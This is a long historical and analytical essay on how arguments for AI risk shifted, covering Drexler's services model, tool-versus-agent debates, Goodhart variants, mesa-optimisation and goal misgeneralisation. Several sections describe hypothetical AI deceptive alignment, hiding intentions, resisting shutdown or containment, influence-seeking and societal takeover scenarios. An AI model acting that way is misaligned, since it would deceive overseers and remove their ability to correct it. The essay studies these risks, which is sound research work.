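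Completeness is the condition most open to doubt. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Leeds and a job in Lyon, and still has none when the Leeds job comes with a £100 bonus. If the two jobs had been exactly equal in value, the bonus would have made Leeds the better choice, so no set of numbers can represent these preferences. This person could give up Leeds with the bonus for Lyon, then give up Lyon for Leeds without it, and end up £100 worse off. But they can avoid this money pump, without being an expected utility maximiser, by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

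One critic of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and asked for a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing a money pump. Another said Thornley's definition is too strict. Yudkowsky had used the idea more loosely, to mean that an agent which avoids a particular way of defeating itself has a corresponding kind of coherence. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The example of the two jobs still holds, though, because the only extra thing the agent needs to do is remember what it has turned down.

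### Services instead of agents

Even if a highly capable agent would be dangerous, developers might not need one. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, developed this idea in documents he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, then combined them into a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). The report describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, meaning systems that perform particular tasks, and treats agents as one kind of product among many. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a talk at a workshop in Puerto Rico in January 2019, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A set of services becomes general when it includes the service of developing new ones.

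Drexler argues that AI progress could become extremely rapid without an agent that repeatedly improves itself, though many researchers had expected such an agent to be the source of that progress. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can automate human tasks, it can automate these one by one, and each success speeds up work on the rest. A self-improving agent would be harder to build than separate AI services for these tasks, and Drexler sees little that it would add.

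Translation is the report's main example of a safe service. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation and is finished. Doing this well might require superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but the system has no use for money or protection from being switched off. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal with a deadline, which gives it little reason to acquire resources.

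Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation does not necessarily make a system more dangerous. If developers optimise a translator for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something other than translation lowers its score, so stronger optimisation keeps it closer to its task. This is a good argument against the fear that a highly optimised system will develop goals beyond its task. It is less helpful when the score itself is flawed, as with the recommender that promotes fraudulent videos, which is also a bounded service and can be very efficient.

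Yudkowsky had thought a tool would be hardest to use safely for planning. For this use, Drexler distinguishes two ways of scoring advice. Developers who score an adviser by what happens after it speaks reward it for manipulating its client. If they instead score each plan by what would happen if the client followed it, the adviser gains nothing by making the plan sound attractive. Drexler concedes that competition might favour persuasive advisers anyway.

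In a section of the report headed "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler warns that services could help bad actors, produce addictive applications or make dangerous agents easier to build. He says that the conditions under which agent-like behaviour emerges from a collection of services need more study. He also expects human organisations that use these services to pursue power and resources of their own accord. His main claim is the narrower one that the problem of what an AI might choose to do is relatively tractable, which leaves open how people will use it.

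### The pull towards agents

Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that a world of tool AIs would not last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a reply to Karnofsky's 2012 tool AI proposal, but its argument also applies to services.

Its first argument is economic. People hold a system back more as its software improves. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. Branwen illustrates this with a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a mouse slip. Users also want results more than advice. People ask Google Maps for a good route because they want to get somewhere.

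The second argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A learner that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next can outperform one that takes whatever it receives. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, since it can always restrict itself to giving answers. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

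The economic argument is harder for Drexler to answer than Branwen's second argument. In the second, Branwen counts a network's choice of which parts of an input to concentrate on as a kind of action. Such choices did greatly improve machine translation, but a translator that makes them is still one of Drexler's bounded services, with no goal in the outside world. The argument therefore shows that good systems make many internal choices, not that they must be agents of the kind Omohundro feared. Drexler's reply to the economic argument is that people have weak incentives to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are high and speed matters less, but he accepts that they will often hand over tactical ones. An owner who wants an AI to earn money with as little supervision as possible has a reason to prefer an agent, even if separate services could do all the productive work.

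Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a related argument that does not depend on the market. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own, so the best plan may be to have the AI carry out the work. The owner may be tempted by this plan, but still has to agree to it before the AI can act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the economic argument that AI companies were trying to make their systems agentic because their users wanted it.

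### Taking the case for concern apart

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, attended the conference in Puerto Rico where Drexler spoke, and was surprised by how differently the participants explained their concern about AI. He had thought the explanations he had heard before were aspects of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) separated six arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

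The first argument, "Maximisers are dangerous", combines the previous decade's argument with the claim that the AI will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. Ngo called this the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field. It comes first because he ordered the arguments roughly from the most specific to the most general. He noted that Drexler and Shah had disputed the relevance of utility maximisation, while others, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had disputed the claim about speed.

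The second argument is that even people who knew exactly what they wanted would not know how to make an AI try to do it, because a trained system may extend what it has learned in unexpected ways. In the third, ordinary companies compete to deploy AI systems whose decisions become too complex for people to correct, and people gradually lose control of the economy. The fourth is that no human being can safely hold enormous power, so an AI that faithfully carried out one person's values would not be enough. The fifth concerns misuse and accidents, from new weapons to permanent dictatorship. The last is that AI will have very large effects, so it is worth trying to influence them. Several of the disasters on this list do not require a single maximiser, and in a few the AI does exactly what its users ask.

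Four months later, *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described how the arguments had changed since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On his reading, Bostrom's book combined a focus on alignment with an assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. The jump mattered to the argument because it would let one system overpower everyone else, leave no time for trial and error, and mean that no weaker system had first tried to deceive people and failed. Later writers, among them Christiano and Grace, dropped the jump and kept the focus on alignment. Others turned to risks such as misuse and war between great powers.

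This change is separate from the one between agency and optimisation. An agent with bad goals could gain power over a weekend or over thirty years, and a flawed target could also do its damage quickly or slowly. Adamczewski's history is good evidence that the case for concern was changing by 2019, but only indirect evidence that researchers were losing interest in agents.

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Drexler's in Oxford, made the most sustained criticism of the older arguments in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He doubted the sudden jump too. He very roughly estimated at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would one day become radically faster, but if it did, a less than 5 per cent chance that the transition would take two years or less. In a slower transition, he expected people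 to see small failures before large ones.

Garfinkel also questioned the idea that intelligence and goals are developed separately, so that researchers must race to find the right goal before the intelligence arrives. He gives the example of a house-cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust, which may throw away dusty valuables and rip open sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. Nobody would sell such a robot, and developers do not have a capable cleaning robot until they can teach it what people want from a clean house. Progress on goals and progress on ability therefore have to go together. This argument is persuasive where the faults show up in testing. It is less reassuring about Ngo's second argument, in which a system behaves well in training but badly in situations its developers never tried.

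His objection to the instrumental convergence thesis is that a claim about most possible goals does not show that a particular AI's goal is probably one of them. If each of an aeroplane's 100 windows can be open or closed, only one of about 10³⁰ combinations has them all closed, yet engineers choose that one. The likelihood of a design depends on the process that selects it. The same question applies to a result that the researcher Alex Turner obtained at about this time. Turner showed that for most reward functions drawn at random, the best strategies steer towards positions that keep more final outcomes open, which is a precise form of seeking power. Developers do not draw reward functions at random, as Turner acknowledged, so the theorem describes a pressure that their choices may or may not counteract.

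Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow. He complained that the detailed arguments had serious gaps, while the newer ones he found more plausible often consisted of a couple of blog posts. He was uneasy that people were changing careers and giving millions of dollars on that basis.

### What a change of argument proves

The variety of arguments worried Ngo. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, that is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. He called this weak evidence and gave a counterexample, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. People who feared nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have worried about deliberate use, accidental use, political instability or a chain reaction far larger than planned. Their concern would have been justified, although some of their reasons would have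 been wrong.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, replied in the comments that many of the supposedly new arguments were old. Early writers had worried about the flaws in human values, and some had feared a world of competing AIs as well as a single dominant one, but they had written less about these things than about maximisers. Ngo then distinguished three possible explanations for the change. New people might have joined because of the old arguments and then found different ones, the original proponents might have changed their minds, or mostly the emphasis might have changed. He thought the first two would count slightly against the field, and he doubted that any one of the three explained most of the change.

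Dai answered that the arguments in an important field would also change, and that these had changed no more than he would expect. Another commenter pointed to AI's recent successes at narrow tasks. If developers could build dangerous abilities piece by piece, the case for concern no longer depended on an AI that improved itself, so dropping that premise was a response to evidence. This is a reasonable defence of some of the changes, but it does not cover the coherence argument, which Shah challenged on logical grounds that had been available since 2008. Ngo later decided that his first three arguments, and the stronger version of his sixth, were all aspects of a single argument that people would be creating a second species more intelligent than their own.

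The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a similar view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In a footnote on Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo, he agrees that the arguments have drifted in some places but finds that their "basic thrust" has been "pretty constant". In his summary, advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reason to disempower people. His own version does not rely on utility functions or require a sudden jump. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He multiplied rough probabilities for six premises and put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

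Carlsmith's argument thus still depends on AI systems being agents, but no longer on their being maximisers. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to avoid the clean-up, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. He accepts that AI systems that don't seek power could cause a great deal of harm, but he thinks people would find that harm easier to notice and correct before it became a catastrophe.

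## 2017 to 2021: optimisation becomes a subject of its own

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, but some failures can happen without one. A school that admits pupils by exam score can select for the wrong thing without anyone planning it, and so can an algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters. From 2017 several researchers studied failures of this kind in their own right. Their work on optimisation let people discuss the danger without first settling whether an AI would have goals. They were not trying to do away with the idea of agents, and two of them, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, were also writing about how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of.

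### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed the idea with a simple model. In it, a "regulator", which can be a person or an algorithm, cannot measure the true value of each option, so it keeps the options that score above a threshold on a proxy.

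Garrabrant's examples come from basketball. Height helps, so a coach who picks tall players will do better than one who picks at random. But skill also depends on other things, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who by Garrabrant's account was only 6 feet 3 inches tall. Garrabrant calls this regressional Goodhart. It occurs whenever a proxy, such as height, is not identical to the goal, because selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them.

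In the simplest case one can calculate the size of the effect. Let a video's score M be its true quality G plus an error X, all measured from the average:

M = G + X

Suppose that G and X are independent and follow bell curves of equal variance, and that a video scores m. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so the score gives no reason to credit one more than the other. Their expected values must be equal, and they must add up to m. Therefore

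expected G, given M = m, is m ÷ 2

If quality and error have equal variance, a video that scores 6 points above average is, on average, 3 points better than average. If the variances differ, the expected quality is m multiplied by the variance of G and divided by the sum of the two variances, so when the error has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is only a quarter of the score. A regulator who faces only this problem should still choose the top scorer, but expect its quality to be lower than its score.

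Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous, because harder selection can make the result worse. Height goes with basketball skill among people of ordinary heights, but the link fails far outside that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version, in which many options are plotted on a graph with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical. The points form a cloud that slopes upwards to the right, and every point outside a large circle centred on the average is removed. If only a handful of points remain, the one furthest to the right will usually have a higher true value than average. If an enormous number remain, it will lie close to the circle's rightmost edge, where the true value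 is exactly average. Stronger selection therefore first improves the true value and then loses the whole gain, even though proxy and goal remain correlated across the cloud. Garrabrant's suggested remedy is to choose an option that scores well, but not so well that it falls outside the familiar range, which is what Taylor's quantilizers are designed to do.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and take up basketball. One can recognise this failure because it disappears when one looks for cases where the proxy is already high instead of forcing it up. Manheim and Garrabrant give the examples of a developer who picks a windy site and builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind, and a teacher who changes the grades. Garrabrant could not think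 of a good AI example in 2017, but Omohundro's chess robot, which increases the number in its register instead of winning games, seems to be one.

In adversarial Goodhart, using a proxy gives someone else a reason to corrupt it. Aspiring professional athletes may lie about their height if they know that teams want tall players. In Garrabrant's much graver example, an AI with its own goals behaves well while it is too weak to take over, because people are using its behaviour to decide whether to trust it.

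Of the taxonomy's four kinds of failure, only adversarial failure requires an agent, human or machine, whose goals conflict with the regulator's. In the discussion of *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim said that he and Garrabrant had been clear in their paper that this kind was less well understood than the others and needed further work. The fraudulent videos in the earlier recommender example could be a case of either adversarial or extremal failure. If swindlers write the titles to attract clicks, the failure is adversarial, and they will respond to a better filter by writing better titles. If the titles are misleading by accident, the failure is extremal, and the titles will not change in response to the filter.

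### Why small flaws can matter

Garrabrant's next essay on the subject, *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), explains why MIRI did so much pure mathematics when experiments might have seemed more urgent. A number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a one in 32,000 chance of exceeding 4. If someone draws a million such numbers and keeps the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4. An engineer could reasonably ignore that possibility in the first case, but in the second it is the normal outcome.

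Another example shows how a small error in the target matters more as optimisation gets stronger. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will probably be close to 0 or close to 1, with the chances split about 49 to 51. If the target should have been 0.501, the correct split would be about 51 to 49, so hardly anyone would notice the mistake. If you draw 10,000 numbers instead, the one furthest from 0.499 will be close to 1, with about one chance in a billion of being close to 0. The one furthest from 0.501 will just as surely be close to 0, so an error of 0.002 moves the result from one extreme to the other.

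Garrabrant concludes that approximate knowledge is enough to deal with an asteroid or a plague, but not to build something that optimises strongly. He wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines, rather than certainty that an AI system is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

The example works because its target lies almost exactly halfway between the extremes. If the target were 0.3, an error of 0.002 would make no difference, because the furthest number would be close to 1 either way. The essay therefore shows that a tiny flaw can decide the outcome under strong selection, but not that most tiny flaws do. How often real objectives lie this close to a tipping point is an empirical question.

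### When training produces a searcher

The options being selected so far, such as videos, have been passive. Machine learning may be different, because a training algorithm selects among models, and a model could run a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues including Garrabrant, examined this possibility.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose among models the base objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches under an explicit objective, called the mesa-objective. The prefix comes from a Greek word taken there to mean "below". The term mesa-optimiser refers to the whole network, or at least the algorithm it runs, not to a separate agent inside it. The programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective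 training found that performed well.

Suppose that developers train a system to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A system that aims for doors and a system that aims for red things will earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first will go to a door and the second to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second system pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the base objective, reaching the door, only on the training data. A system that had learned badly might bump into walls, but a pseudo-aligned system still navigates well while pursuing an objective its developers did not intend.

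The paper uses this gap to divide the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want. If they want the system to get out of the building but the reward also counts cupboard doors, outer alignment has failed. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the system that prefers red things fails at this even if the reward is perfect. The paper presents deceptive alignment as the most worrying possibility, in which a capable mesa-optimiser learns to behave as if it shared the base objective when it does not.

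The distinction also helps with Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a bottle cap has a "behavioural objective", which is to behave like a bottle cap, but they don't consider this interesting or useful. They look instead at whether a system searches internally, and expect one that does to push the world in a consistent direction. They concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

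### When training might favour search

Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that fits into a few rules, so training has no use for a model that searches. Other tasks may be different. To explain why, the paper counts optimisation in bits, as Yudkowsky did. Let P be the number of bits that training can supply, N the number of different situations the model must handle, and x the bits that the model's own search adds each time it runs. Training must spend f(x) bits to create that search, and it spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

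(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose that training can supply 100 bits, and that a search worth 10 bits uses up 60 of them. With a single maze, a model without search gets 100 bits and a model with search gets 40 + 10 = 50, so memorising the route is better. With 100 mazes, the model without search gets 1 bit per maze and the model with search gets 0.4 + 10 = 10.4. The two are equal at six mazes. With more than six, search is better, because the model can use all 10 bits of it in every maze.

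The formula assumes that every situation needs a completely different strategy. In practice, much of what a model learns in one maze will help in the next, which reduces the effective number of situations and weakens the case for search. The paper calls the formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

Their other argument is that training tends to favour simpler, more compact models, other things being equal. The list of turns that solves one very long maze is long, while a general method for finding a path is short, so training on that one maze might produce a model that can solve any maze. Tasks that involve predicting people may also favour search, since people plan, and a model that can represent planning may be able to use the same machinery to do its own.

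Other features of training may make mesa-optimisers less likely. Developers often use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, which favours a model that stores many ready-made rules rather than one that searches for answers each time it runs. Training also usually improves a model in small steps, so it may never produce an excellent searcher if partly formed search procedures perform badly. Training many systems on narrow tasks, as in Drexler's services, could also make mesa-optimisers less likely.

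Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments. They said that current systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser. The best chess and Go programs did search, but their programmers had written the search procedure by hand. These programs show that search is useful in such games, but not whether training alone would produce it.

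### Does an optimiser have to search?

The definition soon attracted criticism, beginning with *Selection vs Control*, Demski's response to the mesa-optimiser paper. Demski distinguishes selection, which compares options it can discard, from control, which gets only one path through the world, and points out that selection is easier to measure. To score a selection process, one can list the options and see how the winner ranks. A guided missile, an example of control, has only one flight. To measure how small a target it hit, one must decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided missile would have done, and two observers could reasonably give different answers.

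Some cases are harder to classify. Demski counts a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds as an example of control, because the gambler cannot undo any losses, even though being able to try any machine at any time resembles selection. Each process can also contain the other. Engineers may use selection to find a robot's controller by searching through thousands of designs, but deciding which design to test next is a form of control, because they cannot recover the time taken to test a bad one.

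The difference could affect how a system fails. Demski suggests that a powerful controller that does not search might be severely misaligned but would not plan a betrayal step by step. He adds that nobody understood mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

Joar Skalse, who also co-wrote the mesa-optimiser paper, made a related distinction in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). One sense applies to a program that solves a mathematical optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest cattle feed with enough protein. The other applies to something that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. A program can do either without the other. The feed program solves its problem without pushing its environment in any direction. A very simple reinforcement learner, which just looks up what has worked before in each situation, pushes its environment in a direction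 but runs no search.

Skalse used the distinction to criticise Bostrom's argument that a tool with a powerful enough search might plan to acquire more computers and remove anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse could find no explanation in the argument of how a program that solves problems becomes one that acts on the world. A program that solves equations quickly differs from one that solves equations while preventing people from switching it off, and the first may be better at solving equations.

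Readers offered several ways to fill the gap. One agreed that a solver would not generally rewrite itself into something that steers the world, but thought training could do this from outside, by first producing a solver and later modifying it. Another pointed out that if someone encoded the workings of the world as a logical formula and asked a very powerful solver which actions would achieve a goal, the answer would be a plan. A third argued that every solver already acts on its environment, because it runs on a physical computer. Another reader replied that any running computer changes its surroundings, but an optimiser in the second sense must systematically bring about a particular state of them. That reply convincingly answers the third suggestion but does not affect the first two, in which the danger depends on how people train a solver and what they ask it, and not only on how powerful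 its search is.

### The "malign generalisation" dispute

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) objected that if a system can steer without searching, it can also steer towards the wrong thing. Read strictly, the definition of a mesa-optimiser may exclude humans, the mesa-optimiser paper's main example, because presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective function for the rest to maximise. Very simple networks can also show the failure that paper describes. A small network trained to open chests with keys may learn to head for the nearest key, and so behave like a collector of keys, although it does no search. The essay proposed the term "malign generalisation" instead, which it credited to Hjalmar Wijk, for cases where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not.

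Another example from the same debate is a spacecraft trained to land on a pad that was always red. Its control system might learn separate rules for firing each thruster according to where the red ground is. On different terrain, those rules could land the craft gently in the wrong place.

A sceptic replied that someone who plans a terrorist attack must be searching for plans that serve an aim, and asked for a realistic case of serious harm without such a search. The answer was that the definition requires an explicit objective, and planning does not prove that the planner has one. The distinction matters for research because if a network stores its objective in one place, people might learn to find and read it before they use the network, but there may be nothing to read if the objective is only implied by thousands of separate habits.

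Commenters suggested compromises. One thought that the term "optimisation" committed researchers to too much theory, but that they should keep talking about goals. Another wanted to keep the word "mesa-optimiser" and apply it to any network that people can usefully interpret as having goals, whether or not it runs a search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* later proposed drawing no line and counting everything from full search to simple lookup tables, on the grounds that realistic strategies of any kind compress what they have learned and can generalise in the wrong direction.

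The objectors were right that the failure can occur without search, and later work mostly defined it by behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish a system that loses its abilities in a new situation from one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. Another experiment showed both failures in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner without difficulty and kept losing points.

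The sceptic's question about serious harm is harder to dismiss. A collection of habits may fail in many ways, but a system that can search can find new ways to achieve its objective when circumstances change. Researchers had not yet settled how much danger remains without search.

### Optimisation without an optimiser

Malign generalisation still assumes that one can identify the system whose goal has gone wrong. *The ground of optimization* (2020) tries to avoid this assumption. Flint defines optimisation as something a whole physical system does when it moves to a small set of target states despite disturbances. The wider range of states it can start from is called its "basin of attraction".

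A ball in a bowl meets Flint's definition of an optimising system. The basin of attraction is the inside of the bowl, the target is the bottom, and a ball nudged up the side rolls back down. If a harder push sends it over the rim, it does not return, and in Flint's terms the optimising system has died. A capped bottle of water does not meet the definition, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, which makes the target no smaller than the starting range. A drop that gets out also does not return.

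The same test applies to computation. A program can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer by a different route, whereas most other programs would crash or go wrong. One definition therefore covers both some of Skalse's mathematical solvers and his environment-steering systems, provided the computer counts as part of the physical world.

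Flint used the example of a tree to explain why he wanted to drop the boundary between agent and environment. A tree cut down to the base of its trunk may still sprout and grow tall again, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Even its DNA can't be singled out as the optimiser, because DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and damage to a few copies would make little difference. Flint compared looking for the responsible part to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

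Flint suggests three ways to compare optimising systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive. The ball can recover from a nudge, but not from being reshaped into a cube. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, as with a robot moving a vase. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would make the system pursue a different target just as robustly. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could send the vase to another room, but no microscopic change will make the ball settle halfway up the bowl, and redirecting the tree would require altering the genes in all its cells. Retargetability is the closest of the three to the ordinary idea of having a goal, and Flint suggests that it may be a sign of something like an agent.

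A critical review published with the essay objected that the definition was largely the mathematical concept of an attractor, and that it left out what makes AI dangerous. The reviewer argued that agency is optimisation plus learning, so an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, "optimisation risks" would include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, both of which need very different remedies from AI. The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimised without being an agent, since Flint had offered only a tree. *Defining optimization* makes a milder complaint, calling simple attractors a boring kind of optimisation because people usually care about optimisation when it is surprising or impressive.

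The criticism is fair if the aim is to define AI risk. But the breadth of Flint's definition is useful for describing optimisation in general, because researchers can say that a laboratory, a market or a group of AI services is moving robustly towards some outcome without identifying who is directing it. Fitting the definition doesn't show that any of them is dangerous.

### Goal-directedness as a separate question

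By 2021 researchers had several definitions of optimisation but no agreed account of how these related to goals. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature that year and drew from it five tests for any definition of goal-directedness. A definition should not count every utility function as a goal, since Shah's twitching robot would then qualify as goal-directed. The more goal-directed a system is, the more describing it by its goals should help predict its behaviour. It should also adapt better to new circumstances, look further ahead, and pursue its goal more efficiently.

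The last test requires only enough competence to show what the goal is. A poor chess player is trying to win just as a grandmaster is. The test about looking ahead comes almost entirely from writing on AI alignment. Psychologists and philosophers will call short-sighted behaviour goal-directed, but an AI that resists being switched off, or hides its intentions until later, must care about more than the next moment.

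The three reviewers then asked whether goal-directedness was the same as optimisation, and found that it was not. Writers who define goals by a system's internal structure usually assume that a goal-directed system must search, which makes such systems a special kind of searcher. But those who define goals by behaviour often count a thermostat as goal-directed, even though it does not search, so the two groups cannot agree on which concept is broader.

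Flint's concept does not fit neatly either. He had classed goal-directed agents as a kind of optimising system, but the poor chess player has a goal and does not reliably reach it, so the player and the board may not form an optimising system. A tree and its surroundings do form one, though the tree hardly passes the tests for having a goal.

Some authors used "agency" interchangeably with "goal-directedness", while others required more of an agent. Under one definition from outside AI research, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively affect them, and succeed or fail by some norm. Its proponents add that a system is not a proper model of agency if it only follows norms imposed from outside, such as an objective function written by someone else. On that view, many of the AI systems that worry alignment researchers would not be agents, however skilfully they pursued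 a goal.

The reviewers chose to work on goal-directedness because it seemed the most tractable of these ideas. Shah, who commented on a draft, agreed that the test about prediction reasonably captured what people mean by a goal. But he wanted a definition in order to understand AI risk, and he doubted that one based on this test could help much with that.

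## 2019 to 2022: the case that optimisation is the danger

The work on definitions left open whether optimisation could cause a catastrophe with no single goal-driven agent behind it. Between 2019 and 2022 several writers argued that it could. Some described societies that lose control of their future without any particular person or machine causing it. Others argued that a powerful enough plan is dangerous even if the system that wrote it has no goals.

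### Failure without a villain

In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how things could go wrong because AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Christiano was one of the researchers who had stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He thought failure would probably not look like the stereotypical AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

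Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than other goals, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap because it can try so many more strategies. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. If you want to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he hopes for, trial and error won't work, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to measure a fall in reported crime than a fall in actual crime.

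In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", a police force that aims for few complaints and a public sense of security might begin by catching more criminals. Later it would find it easier to hide its failures and suppress complaints. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. But as the system became more complex, the measures would also be chosen by trial and error and judged by some other simple measure. A country that abandoned this approach would fall behind its rivals. People really would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong.

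This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society, and the argument depends on whether people could keep correcting the measures. Carlsmith later argued that people would find it easier to notice and correct harm from systems that don't seek power. Christiano's answer is that optimised systems would also control how harm is noticed and corrected. He offers a plausible mechanism but no evidence about its speed, and schools that teach to the test have mostly kept working badly rather than collapsed.

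The second half of the post brings back something like an agent. Training tries out huge numbers of policies, or rules for choosing what to do. A policy that sought influence for its own sake would score well, since doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce one. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match the intended one. But training changes a policy gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to raise its score.

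Once such policies existed, a test for good behaviour would favour those best at appearing well behaved. Catastrophe might come during a war or a natural disaster, when many automated systems failed together and people could no longer manage without them. Christiano saw no clear distinction between a proxy that has broken down and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy, so the two halves of his account describe one process at different stages.

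Andrew Critch, a co-author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, looked further beyond the individual system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) concerns processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

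In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow, and form what Critch calls a production web. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production eventually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

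Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, until the strict countries give in. The ending is the same, because competition to produce more works as a control loop that removes whatever is slow, including people. Critch's collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, put the idea in terms of roles. He argued that explaining such an outcome requires asking whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, as well as what individual firms chose to do.

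A commenter objected that a firm whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted could also automate fully and join the web, and asked when it would use its resources against those shareholders. In Critch's story, though, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so the machines are already misaligned, and this misalignment may cause the damage.

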